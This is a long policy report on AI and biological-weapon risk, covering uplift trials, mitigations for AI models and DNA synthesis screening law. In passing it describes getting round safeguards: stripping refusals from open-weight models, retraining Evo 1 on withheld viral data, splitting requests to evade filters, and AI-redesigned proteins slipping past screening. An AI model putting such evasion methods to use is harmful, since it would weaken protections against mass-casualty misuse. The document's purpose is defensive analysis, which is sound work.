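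Active Site's results suggest that individual skills are easier to learn than skeptics often assume, but that combining them remains hard. More than half of the internet group grew cells without AI or a teacher, though Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. That result supports Jia and colleagues. But only about 6 percent of all participants completed the three core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts, which is what Olvera would predict.

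The reanalysis also weakens the skeptics' case by showing that bad advice caused some of the apparent lack of practical skill, since advice is the part developers are improving fastest. The advice is still unreliable, though. In Anthropic's tests of its 2026 models, long plans still contained errors that would have made them fail, and people who already knew the subject were best able to catch those errors, so a novice working alone might follow a bad plan to the end.

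Benchmarks clearly overstated how useful the 2025 models would be to beginners. The novices in Active Site's laboratory had access to o3, the model that had outperformed 94 percent of virologists, and finished the core tasks no more often than people without it. In a benchmark, the model gets a question that an expert has already worded well, whereas a beginner in a laboratory first has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it. Anthropic also doubts one of its own automated tests and plans to drop it, because a design can pass even if it isn't likely to work in a real organism. High scores are a good reason to run more realistic trials, which provide better evidence.

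The difficulty of obtaining materials is harder to assess. Hong and colleagues left acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory out of their trial, so it provides no evidence on whether these steps would stop someone. Reports differ on how easy these steps have become. SFist notes that people can buy synthetic DNA commercially and outsource parts of the laboratory work, while Olvera counts sourcing among the difficult steps but thinks AI helps with it substantially.

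The last obstacle is motive. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says terrorism is rare because most people don't want to commit it. Those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological weapon. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36, or about one in 5,800, used a biological weapon. At least half of those 36 attacks killed nobody.

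Biological attacks may be rare because few people want to carry one out, as participants in the Livermore workshop suspected, or because those who want to don't know how. AI would matter much more in the second case. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, had the motive, but Mouton and colleagues say its biological attack failed because it poorly understood the bacterium it used. A model might have supplied some of that understanding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that powerful AI could give malicious people of average ability the expertise they lack, and that with enough of them, one will eventually succeed. Both his argument and Manheim's depend on how many people would try, which nobody knows.

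### The parts nobody has measured

Active Site's trial tested beginners on a few of the steps between intention and attack, using models that are now more than a year old. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months and starting now to design ones for people who already have expertise. The evidence on experts has the larger gap. AI may help them more than novices because they are more likely to ask good questions and spot bad answers, but Anthropic's trials with trained biologists stopped at written plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that adding tools that let a model carry out tasks by itself could make it more capable still.

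GovAI also says that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. The Active Site trial may overstate it because participants could work openly, with equipment and materials already in place, whereas an attacker would have to find both while avoiding attention. But the trial may also understate it, because participants had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home or ask another person for help. An attacker could spend years and recruit someone who already had the skills.

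Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make and release a weapon, so they cannot test the whole process. They can measure some steps with harmless substitutes, but they have to guess at the others and at how success in one step affects the next. Even if they measured uplift precisely at every step, they would know only how much AI multiplies the risk. To estimate the risk itself, they would also need to know how likely an attack was without AI. If AI makes an attack 1.4 times as likely, a yearly chance of one in a million becomes about one in 700,000, while a chance of one in 100 becomes about one in 70. Those two risks would justify very different spending on mitigations, and researchers cannot tell from the trials which is closer to the truth.

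## Which mitigations did the first workshop propose, and how would they work?

Attal-Juncqua and colleagues write that the January teams' mitigations for AI models, infrastructure, supply chains and governance included technical, policy, operational and organizational measures. Neither their summary nor RAND's summary of the May workshop names the individual proposals, so readers can't tell from the summaries who would carry out each measure or how the teams thought it might fail.

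Some of the same people wrote other publications that explain how the main types of mitigation in this field would work. These publications are not evidence that the January teams proposed any particular measure.

### Seven priorities

Dettman and colleagues provide the most orderly list. The reports they drew on had usually covered one mitigation or a handful, which made the options hard to compare. Dettman and colleagues judged how feasible each one looked and how much difference it could make, and recommended developing seven first:

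1. Remove hazardous information from AI models, or make the models unlearn it (a group of five techniques).
2. Filter what goes into biological design tools and what comes out.
3. Build AI agents that work on biosecurity.
4. Pay people who find and report flaws in safeguards, through "bug bounty" programs.
5. Enforce the protections that already exist for materials and equipment.
6. Improve biosurveillance (continuous monitoring for signs of an outbreak) and attribution (working out whether someone caused it, and who).
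7. Check design records and activity logs before making DNA.

The ratings behind this list are projections rather than observations of failed attacks, so a measure could rank highly because experts find it plausible and still do little. RAND circulated the list in September 2025 as a working paper, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, before its 2026 journal publication.

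The seven mitigations do not include managed access or the sharing of warning signs between AI companies, although RAND included both in its August 2026 strategy. Attal-Juncqua helped write both documents, so the omission is only weak evidence that RAND's researchers doubt these measures.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers can keep hazardous material out of the data a model learns from. They first decide what counts as hazardous, such as detailed instructions for altering a pathogen. Then they search the training data for it using keywords or classifiers (programs that sort material into categories), delete what they find, and train the model on the rest. A biological design tool learns from sequences instead of text, so its developers can leave out the genomes of chosen viruses.

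*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the examples of ESM3-open, Evo 1 and Evo 2, whose developers left some viral data out of training. The resulting models did worse on tasks related to misuse but kept their overall abilities. A vaccine researcher might notice the difference, though a scientist who designs industrial enzymes hardly would, because knowledge of pathogens helps people make vaccines as well as modify dangerous viruses, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, points out in a brief on safeguards. Developers also have to decide what to leave out before training, when they know least about what the model will be able to do.

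Developers can try unlearning, which means training a finished model further to overwrite particular knowledge while leaving the rest intact. The Forum classes this as experimental and warns that others may be able to reverse it with modest effort. The model may also reconstruct the lost knowledge from related knowledge it retains. Another experimental idea is to train models on false but plausible instructions, so that anyone who tries to misuse the models fails. This is one of the less attractive options because legitimate researchers could follow the same false instructions.

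Evo 1 is the clearest case of data removal failing. Its developers published the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), and other researchers retrained it on viral data that the developers had left out of its training data. According to the Belfer Center, this made the model significantly better at predicting traits such as virulence and the ability to escape immune defenses. Retraining takes some skill, so removing data may still stop a novice who can't do it, but it would do little to stop a capable laboratory.

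Those researchers could undo the safeguard only because they could get the data. Most large databases of genetic sequences are open to everyone. In February 2026 a group of university researchers proposed in *Science* to restrict a small set of new, high-risk datasets, using five tiers that resemble the biosafety levels of laboratories. Anyone could use data in the lowest tier. The next tiers would require users to register, then to prove their identity and institution, and then to get approval for their research. In the top tier, users would analyze the data in a secure system without downloading anything, and the government would review the results and strictly control any models trained on the data.

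The U.S. National Institutes of Health already does something similar with human genetic data, so the idea is practical. But it cannot bring back data that people have already copied, which may include much of what a misuser would want.

Few developers of biological models report taking any such precautions. According to the Belfer Center, the research group Epoch AI reviewed about 370 of these models and found that fewer than 3 percent of the accompanying publications documented safeguards such as evaluations, access controls or data filtering. Many of the models may be harmless, so the lack of documented safeguards is not necessarily negligent. The Forum says data filtering is "becoming increasingly common" for biological tools, but given Epoch AI's figure, perhaps a few prominent developers do it and most others either don't or don't mention it.

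### Filtering requests and answers

Filtering leaves the knowledge in the model and controls what reaches the user. One classifier scores the user's request and blocks it if the score is too high. If the request passes, the model writes an answer, and a second classifier checks it before the user sees it. The developer can adjust both classifiers after release and relax them for trusted users, neither of which is possible when the data is left out of the model's training.

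Companies commonly filter language models this way. Anthropic, for instance, trains its classifiers on written rules about which content is acceptable. But in a brief from 2025 or earlier, the Forum described such filters for biological design tools as only theoretical. Dettman and colleagues were therefore recommending that someone develop a technique that was still unproven.

The difficulty is recognizing a dangerous output. A language model that explains how to make a toxin uses words that a classifier can learn to spot. A design tool may produce a string of letters representing a protein, which a filter can easily compare with known toxins. But a new protein could do the same damage without resembling any of them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) convened specialists on this problem in September 2024. They concluded that future filters would also have to judge a design by its structure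 or predicted function, Teran reports for NTI. Such a filter could only be as accurate as scientists' predictions of what a protein does.

Even a good filter can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones, because attackers are so rare. Suppose 20 of every million biology requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 95 percent of those and only 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 19 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 500 would be malicious. The real numbers are unknown, but any filter for a very rare threat has this problem to some degree.

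The harmless requests the filter blocked would come disproportionately from people who work on pathogens, including those developing vaccines. In a white paper on design tools, EBRC (2025), a research consortium for engineering biology, judges mitigations by their effect on beneficial research as well as on risk, and argues that restrictions should be proportionate. That seems right for filters, because a developer can always catch a few more attackers by blocking many more scientists.

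Two of the other priorities, bug bounties and AI agents, could make filters work better. Bug bounties give outsiders a reason to report a flaw to the developer before an attacker finds it, but a month without reports does not prove that a safeguard has no flaws. AI agents could help with the thousands of false alarms, for example by sorting blocked requests so that human reviewers see only the difficult ones. Someone would have to check the agents' work, because they would make errors too.

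Filters are most likely to stop people who ask directly for what they want. They are less reliable against users who spread a plan over many messages, because a classifier that checks one message at a time can miss the plan.

### Checking who gets access

Under managed access, the developer keeps a sensitive model on its own servers and lets people use it through an API, an interface for sending requests to a program running on someone else's computer. Applicants show who they are, where they work and what their project is. The developer uses this information, rather than the content of each request, to decide how much of the model they may use.

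NTI published a framework for biological tools in January 2026 that sorts them into four levels of risk. According to the Belfer Center, the checks also depend on whether the user receives API access or a copy of the whole model, with its code, training data and weights. The distinction makes sense because a developer can later cut off API access but cannot take back a copy.

Companies already use several versions of managed access:

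- Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a web server for noncommercial researchers. Scientists objected that they could not run or adapt the model themselves, and the company then released code and gave eligible academics the weights on request.
- EvolutionaryScale sells API access to its ESM3 model and gives academic researchers a smaller, less capable version that they can download.
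- OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, in May 2026. It committed to restricting public access and to sponsoring use by vetted biodefense organizations and by the U.S. and allied governments.

The AlphaFold case shows that the pressure comes from researchers. Science depends on their being able to inspect and modify each other's tools, so a developer that restricts a popular tool will face complaints from people whose opinion it values. Identity checks also take time and reduce privacy, and they are likely to be hardest on independent scientists and those at institutions the developer doesn't know.

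Running the system also costs money, which is a problem for the university groups that develop many design tools. In 2024 NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* proposed a shared platform for managed access to these tools. The Belfer Center now wants the federal government to provide one with built-in monitoring.

Managed access would seriously hinder a person with no scientific affiliation, but it offers much less protection against insiders. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, who would probably have qualified for the most sensitive tools. A state program could supply its staff with genuine credentials or build its own model.

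### Watching for patterns

A developer that hosts a model can also log requests and look for suspicious patterns over weeks or months, such as someone returning repeatedly to the same sensitive subject after refusals. It can then ask the user for more proof of identity, restrict the answers, have an employee review the account or, in a serious case, contact the police. Specialists whom NTI consulted thought that the number or timing of requests alone could be a useful warning. That might matter to drug companies, which would rather not have a host read their designs.

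The leading language model companies already monitor for abuse in real time, according to the Belfer Center. Monitoring biological design tools is appealing for much the same reasons, but the Forum considers it theoretical.

Abuse is harder to define than to detect, because a student curious about the history of biological weapons and a researcher testing a model's safeguards could both look alarming in a log. The Forum also describes an experimental response known as tar pitting, in which the developer secretly gives a suspicious user slower or worse answers. If the suspicion is wrong, this is much worse than a refusal, because scientists can complain about being refused but won't know that they were given bad answers.

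Monitoring by one company can miss an attacker who uses several. Someone might split questions between AI models, ask several DNA companies for quotes and buy supplies from different vendors. Each company would see something slightly odd. According to RAND's summary, reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire, these signals can form a recognizable pattern when analyzed together.

To see why, suppose that one customer in a million is dangerous, and that any one company would get a warning about 50 percent of dangerous customers and 1 percent of harmless ones. A warning at one company would then raise the odds that a customer is dangerous 50-fold, to about one in 20,000, which is too low to justify doing much. If three companies shared warnings about the same person, the chance that the person is dangerous would be about one in nine.

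This calculation assumes that the warnings are independent, but for innocent people they often aren't. A virologist might trigger all three through ordinary work. The pooled data would need to include people's occupations, which would make the system more accurate but also more intrusive.

RAND says that no single company, agency or country can build the infrastructure for such sharing alone. California, for example, already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. But those reports concern serious failures, and sharing is most useful for signs too weak for any one company to report.

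Dettman and colleagues' last priority, checking records before DNA synthesis, is a narrower kind of sharing. In a version NTI described in 2024, a design tool would record how a user arrived at a sequence and attach a cryptographic signature, a code that reveals whether anyone has altered the record. The DNA company would receive the record with the order and could use it to judge the customer's intent. This would add to ordinary synthesis screening, because a sequence that looks ambiguous by itself might be easier to judge if the record showed whether the user had made 40 attempts to make a protein more toxic or less toxic.

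In late 2024, NTI's specialists were still working out which information to record and in what format. Researchers may also hesitate to show a supplier how they developed a valuable design. The check works only if honest customers routinely supply records, because otherwise a DNA company cannot treat a missing record as suspicious and an attacker can leave it out.

### When anyone can download the model

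Nearly all of these measures are less effective for open-weight models. Filters, identity checks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a copy on someone else's computer. A bug bounty may still uncover a flaw in such a model, but the developer can fix it only in the next version. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still affects copies, but it changes the model's behavior without removing the dangerous knowledge, and people can undo it with further training.

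Guerra said in her October interview with RAND that the open-weight models whose safeguards RAND cheaply removed were comparable in capability to the leading closed models. She would like developers to build tamper-resistant safeguards but doubts they will ever fully succeed. She also said that closed models are not tamper-proof.

Leaving viral data out of training is the safeguard most likely to keep working after a model is downloaded, at least for a while. To undo it, a person has to find the data and retrain the model, which is more work than removing a model's refusals. This is a good reason to put data removal at the top of a list of mitigations, as Dettman and colleagues do, even though Evo 1 shows that it can fail.

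Open weights also have benefits that a ban would remove. They let researchers study models and let hospitals or companies run them without sending data to a third party. The Belfer Center recommends that developers assess the potential for misuse before releasing the weights of advanced biological tools, under mandatory, risk-based federal standards. Such standards could affect future releases in the United States, but they would not affect models already in circulation and would have little effect on models from developers in other countries.

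As long as capable open models exist, restrictions on closed models may mostly affect people who lack the skill to switch. The restrictions are still useful, since those people probably outnumber the experts. But open models make it more important to have defenses that don't depend on which model an attacker uses, starting with controls on physical materials.

### Enforcing the rules on materials

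The Federal Select Agent Program already sets strict rules for US laboratories that possess listed pathogens and toxins, which must write security and safety plans for the government to review. Better enforcement would cost established laboratories less than a new system would, because they already have to comply with these rules. It could stop individuals and small groups who need to get a listed organism from someone else.

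The list is also the program's main weakness. The Belfer Center says it is a federal crime to develop a listed agent without authorization, but not to develop a new pathogen that isn't on the list. AI design tools could make that gap more important.

Cloud labs, which use automated equipment to run experiments that customers send over the internet, create another gap. They could reduce an attacker's need for the practical skills that many novices struggled with in the Active Site trial. U.S. biosafety requirements apply to cloud labs only if they receive federal funding, so better enforcement of existing rules would not affect many of them.

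### Finding an outbreak early

Biosurveillance can detect an outbreak whether it began with an AI-assisted attack, a laboratory accident or an infected bat. It comes too late to prevent a release, but it gives health agencies more time to isolate patients, develop tests and begin work on a vaccine.

Agencies commonly look for unusual patterns in emergency room visits. This method failed in early 2020 because COVID-19 arrived during flu season and its first patients seemed to have the flu. It also depends on people becoming ill enough to see a doctor.

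Sewage can provide an earlier signal. People shed viruses whether or not they seek treatment, and one sample can represent a whole city. During the pandemic, the coronavirus appeared in wastewater four to seven days before the corresponding rise in cases, according to the Belfer Center. If an outbreak doubled every three days, a response that began six days earlier would start with a quarter as many people infected.

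The federal government spent about $500 million from 2021 to 2024 on its wastewater monitoring system, which came to cover about 47 percent of the population, mostly through large urban treatment plants. Extending it to rural areas would cost more per person because each site there serves fewer people. Another federal program, BioWatch, uses about 600 devices in more than 30 jurisdictions to collect air samples and detect an attack. Laboratories need 12 to 36 hours to analyze a sample and decide whether there is a threat.

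Both systems mainly use tests for particular genetic sequences chosen in advance, so they might miss a new or heavily altered organism. The alternative is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. Analysts first establish what is normal for a place and then look for anything unfamiliar or growing unusually fast. AI can help because there is far too much data for people to examine by hand. SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory has begun doing this with wastewater, but there is no national system.

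Metagenomic sequencing costs much more than targeted testing. It also picks up human DNA, which raises privacy concerns, especially if the sample comes from a single building. The Belfer Center recommends removing human sequences and barring police and immigration authorities from using the data unless a law explicitly allows it. Of the measures Dettman and colleagues list, biosurveillance burdens biologists the least because it does not require them to change how they work.

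The proposal's weakness is funding. In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion in grants that supported disease monitoring and laboratory testing. A federal court blocked the cuts to those grants for 23 states and the District of Columbia while their lawsuit proceeds. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance in July 2026. New analytical tools will be of little use to health departments that have lost the staff who collect and send the data.

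### Working out who did it

To attribute an outbreak, investigators need early samples, a history of how the disease spread, and reference material for comparison. They look for signs that somebody engineered the organism. Laboratories tend to reuse the same DNA parts and join them in the same ways, which leaves patterns that a machine learning system can recognize. Some laboratories also add markers, known as watermarks, to identify their own work.

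In a 2020 competition, a machine learning system correctly identified the source laboratory for 81.9 percent of a set of engineered plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use routinely. That is accurate enough to narrow a search but not to accuse a country. The test conditions were also favorable, because such systems can identify only laboratories whose work is in their training data, and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely absent from public collections. The Belfer Center estimates that covering them would take 10 to 100 times as much data, held under strict controls because the collection could help an attacker.

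A secret weapons laboratory would not contribute samples, and a beginner working alone would have no earlier work to match. It is also unclear whether investigators could trace an organism that AI had designed from scratch, or whether attackers could use AI to disguise their habits. The Belfer Center says research on recognizing AI-created organisms is at an early stage.

Even imperfect attribution might prevent an attack by a government that fears retaliation, but it would have less influence on a doomsday cult or anyone who wants credit for the attack. Past investigations are also unlikely to frighten a potential attacker much, since the FBI took until 2008 to attribute the anthrax letters of 2001, and experts still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Attribution is difficult partly because the police want to preserve samples as evidence while health agencies want to share them quickly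 to save lives. Better software will not settle that conflict, and the White House team that used to mediate it has lost staff and expertise.

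## What would it take to put a mitigation into practice?

For every mitigation, the May group had to work out key outcomes, success metrics, required resources, critical stakeholders, enablers and dependencies, and likely challenges. RAND lists these elements in its summary of the second proceedings but does not describe any of the finished plans there.

Most of this is ordinary project management, but biosecurity measures often fail because of ordinary management problems. This section uses synthesis screening to show what the elements are for, because it has a 20-year record of such failures. RAND's summary does not indicate whether the May group wrote a plan for it. Much of the history comes from *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a journal article by three RAND researchers that is separate from the workshop proceedings.

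### What each element is for

An outcome is a change in the world, and a metric is a way to tell whether the change has happened. Without both, people tend to count activity instead. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists three US federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 from 2022 to January 2026. The 18 include letters, reports and bills that died in committee, and none made screening compulsory for the whole market.

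The 2024 federal screening framework had an outcome but no working metric. DNA companies could attest that they complied, but nobody had a formal method for checking, so a company with poor screening could have made the same statement as one with excellent screening.

While enthusiasm is high, it is easy to forget the resources a mitigation needs to keep running. In 2006, seven companies formed a consortium to coordinate their biosecurity practices, and they worked out a procedure with the FBI for reporting suspicious orders. The consortium ran on volunteer labor and eventually became inactive.

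Leaving out a stakeholder creates a gap in coverage. The first federal guidance, from 2010, addressed only companies that sold double-stranded DNA. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) limited it this way because building a dangerous agent from short single strands is harder. But the guidance did not cover resellers or the makers of machines that print DNA until HHS revised it in 2023.

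Dependencies are things a measure needs but that the people carrying it out do not control. The 2024 framework needed technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a testing program from the Department of Homeland Security. It also depended on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before either agency had delivered its part. Enablers are things that help a measure succeed, such as free screening software, which makes it easier for a small company to take part.

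A 2004 law shows what can happen when nobody looks for the challenges a mitigation might face. Congress made it a crime to produce the smallpox virus without authorization, and defined the virus to include anything with at least 85 percent of its gene sequence. That definition arguably covered the much milder virus used as a smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order could mean abetting a serious felony. A virologist reviewing a draft of the law could probably have spotted the problem.

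### How a company checks an order

Software compares the DNA sequence in an order with databases that include dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also compares the protein that the DNA would encode, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Under a common rule called "best match", the software flags a piece of the order if its closest match is a regulated organism. An expert then reviews the flagged order, and the company fills it, asks the customer for more information or refuses.

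Deciding which sequences to flag is difficult. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones, and even a gene found only in a dangerous virus may do no harm by itself. The federal guidance of 2010 and 2023 covered any sequence unique to a regulated organism. After scientists objected to a similar rule in the draft of the 2024 framework, the final version covered only sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Companies could also exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. This approach produces fewer false alarms, but it requires knowledge of what each gene does, which biologists often lack.

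To check a customer, the company confirms who is ordering and compares the name with government lists of people and organizations it may not supply. It looks for warning signs, such as a stated purpose that does not fit the customer's job or an odd shipping arrangement. If the order contains a sequence of concern, the company also asks for evidence of a legitimate use. Scientists without an institution can offer references. Under federal guidance, a company that cannot resolve its doubts should contact a specialist at the nearest FBI field office.

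Each check helps with cases the other cannot settle. A request for part of a toxin gene may be routine from a laboratory that develops antidotes but alarming from a stranger, even though the sequence is the same.

### What tests have found

In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* ordered a piece of the smallpox genome under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London. The piece contained 78 of the genome's roughly 185,000 letters, and he had consulted scientists to make it as harmless as possible. The supplier's failure to stop the order embarrassed the industry into taking screening more seriously.

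A much larger test in 2024 had a worse result. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt found that 36 of 38 companies would supply DNA that someone could have used to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promise to screen orders.

The IGSC called the test misleading, saying the companies knew that the orders had links to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A company that recognized MIT behind the order had some reason to trust it. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, describe the customer as a fictitious organization with no laboratory. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The IGSC was defending its members, while Esvelt started the foundation behind SecureDNA, a screening system,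 and one of Zakaria's coauthors works there. Even on the IGSC's account, the test suggests that a respectable affiliation could get a risky order through screening.

AI created a different problem for the sequence check. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, DNA suppliers, screening companies and other organizations reported in *Science* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening tools no longer recognized them. The team also helped develop a software update, after which the software flagged all but 3 percent of the malicious sequences. Epstein and colleagues give a detection rate only for the updated software, so their figure doesn't show how much the update improved detection.

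The researchers ran the whole test on computers. They did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, as the Hindustan Times points out in *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Some of the 3 percent might have done nothing in a living body. Screening companies had also distributed fixes before the paper appeared, as should happen with this kind of research.

The update did not end the problem. Zakaria and colleagues report that when researchers later tested updated software on shorter pieces of AI-redesigned sequences, performance varied between tools. A detection rate applies only to the software version and test sequences used to measure it. The rate can fall as design tools improve, even if the DNA company changes nothing. A screening plan therefore needs repeated tests and a budget for updates.

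### From voluntary practice to a funding rule

A few American companies were already checking orders for synthetic DNA in the early 2000s. In 2002, researchers had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, using published sequence data and no live virus. The companies wanted to prevent misuse and head off badly designed laws. Five firms founded the IGSC in 2009, and HHS issued its voluntary guidance a year later.

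By 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organization, had found that most companies were following the guidance. It also pointed out that federal grantees and contractors bought so much synthetic DNA that the government could give suppliers a strong incentive to screen by requiring grantees to buy only from those that did. This would not need a new law, because agencies can attach conditions to their grants.

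The 2024 framework applied that idea and set a starting date of April 26, 2025. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes how the requirements would have tightened in stages. Suppliers would at first have checked stretches of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA, against regulated organisms. From October 13, 2026, they would have checked stretches of 50, looked for harmful sequences from unregulated sources, and considered whether several short orders could be combined into something dangerous.

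Nine days after the starting date, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but the replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, even people who followed the subject professionally disagreed about which rules applied, so a university purchasing office had little chance of getting this right. Epstein and colleagues consider the framework rescinded, and they heard from academic researchers who could not agree on whether the older HHS guidance was still in effect. But on October 2, 2026, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the stricter stage would begin on October 13, and that the guidance companies needed for it had not appeared. On the government's own page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR promised an update once there was a new framework.

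The White House issued the replacement, known as NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026. It takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

- Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers.
- To qualify, suppliers must check orders of 50 nucleotides or more with a screening system that NIST has verified. They also have to confirm who their customers are, tell the authorities about flagged orders and retain their records for eight years or more.
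- NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test suppliers and screening systems with simulated attacks.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

This plan is much better than the 2024 framework when judged by RAND's elements. It replaces self-attestation with tests and specifies who has to act. Its weakest element is resources. NIST has to do most of the technical work, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding." If NIST verified no screening systems by October 2027, no supplier could qualify, and the government would have to postpone the rule or leave its grantees with nowhere to buy DNA.

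The policy also binds recipients of federal grants, who are unlikely to be attackers. It reduces risk mainly if it leads suppliers to screen all their customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that a supplier with both federally funded and private customers may do so but does not have to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. By one estimate, a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

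### The bills in Congress

Congress could cover the rest of the market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. It would apply to every company selling synthetic DNA or RNA to American customers and include audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Fines could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk (2026).

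A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31. It appears to be the bill from August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, that ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes as narrower than the Senate's. A third bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would have NIST develop technical standards, which could improve screening, but it would not require anyone to screen.

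Neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197 has become law. If Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative seems to expect them to lapse. It wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, with Commerce writing the rules within a year and reviewing them every two years.

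A law would also last longer than an executive policy, which any later administration can revise, as the fate of the 2024 framework shows. Companies are more likely to invest in screening systems if they expect the requirement to survive the next election.

The bills have broader support than new regulation usually gets. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA companies that already screen would no longer have to compete with firms that save money by not screening, and a disaster involving synthetic DNA would hurt the whole industry. AI companies would bear little of the burden. These motives don't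 make either group wrong, but a planner should give more weight to the DNA companies' support when judging whether the rules are workable.

The bills have broad support but have not made it out of committee. Mehta and Hopkins blame disputes over which body has jurisdiction and a Congress that passes few laws of any kind. At the state level, California passed a law in 2022 that requires its state university system to develop guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards, and legislators there and in New York have since proposed broader rules. A similar attempt in Maryland ended in 2021 after a technology trade group objected that companies would face different laws in different states.

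### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

Britain published guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023. Under it, suppliers should verify every customer, request updated information every 18 months and keep records of sensitive orders for at least three years. Compliance is voluntary. Britain could issue the guidance quickly because it needed no legislation, but the government cannot penalize a supplier that ignores it.

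The European Commission chose regulation. Its proposed Biotech Act, from December 2025, would require every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the European Union to screen, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk. Enforcement could be uneven because some of the 27 member states have far more biosecurity expertise than others. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027.

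New Zealand's proposal for mandatory screening has stalled because it is part of a wider Gene Technology Bill, and the governing parties disagree about the bill's rules on genetically modified organisms. A planner who listed what the bill depended on would have noticed this risk, but sometimes a small measure can pass only as part of a larger one.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
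| U.S. policy NSTM-6 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business | Issued November 5, 2026; full effect in October 2027 |
| U.S. Senate bill S. 3741 | All companies selling to American customers | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| U.S. House bill H.R. 10197 | Companies in interstate and foreign commerce | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| UK screening guidance | Suppliers and users who choose to follow it | In use since October 2024 |
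| EU Biotech Act | All businesses making or selling synthetic nucleic acids in the EU | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers as well as public ones | Stalled |

The House committee's role comes from PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a site that tracks bills.

### How to tell whether screening works

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, a standard for synthetic DNA. It requires suppliers of double-stranded DNA to check sequences of 50 base pairs or more for harmful functions, identify their customers, and confirm that each order fits what they know about the customer. The share of suppliers that meet the standard would be a convenient metric, because it means the same thing in every country. But a certificate mostly shows that a company has a suitable procedure, and is less informative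 about how often that procedure catches a problem. The standard also doesn't cover single-stranded DNA or RNA.

NIST is developing benchmarks that give screening software a set of test sequences and measure which ones it detects. Mehta and Hopkins think these benchmarks will hold up better against AI-designed sequences because they test what the software can detect, rather than whether a company uses a particular list. This is plausible as long as NIST keeps adding new designs. A fixed set of test sequences would go out of date just as a fixed list of pathogens would, and companies might tune their software to pass it.

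A company's software can pass a benchmark, and the company can still ship an order it should have refused because an employee accepted a weak explanation from the customer. Detecting this kind of failure requires realistic test orders. These cost more than benchmarks, and their results depend on who the customer appears to be, which was the point disputed in the 2024 test.

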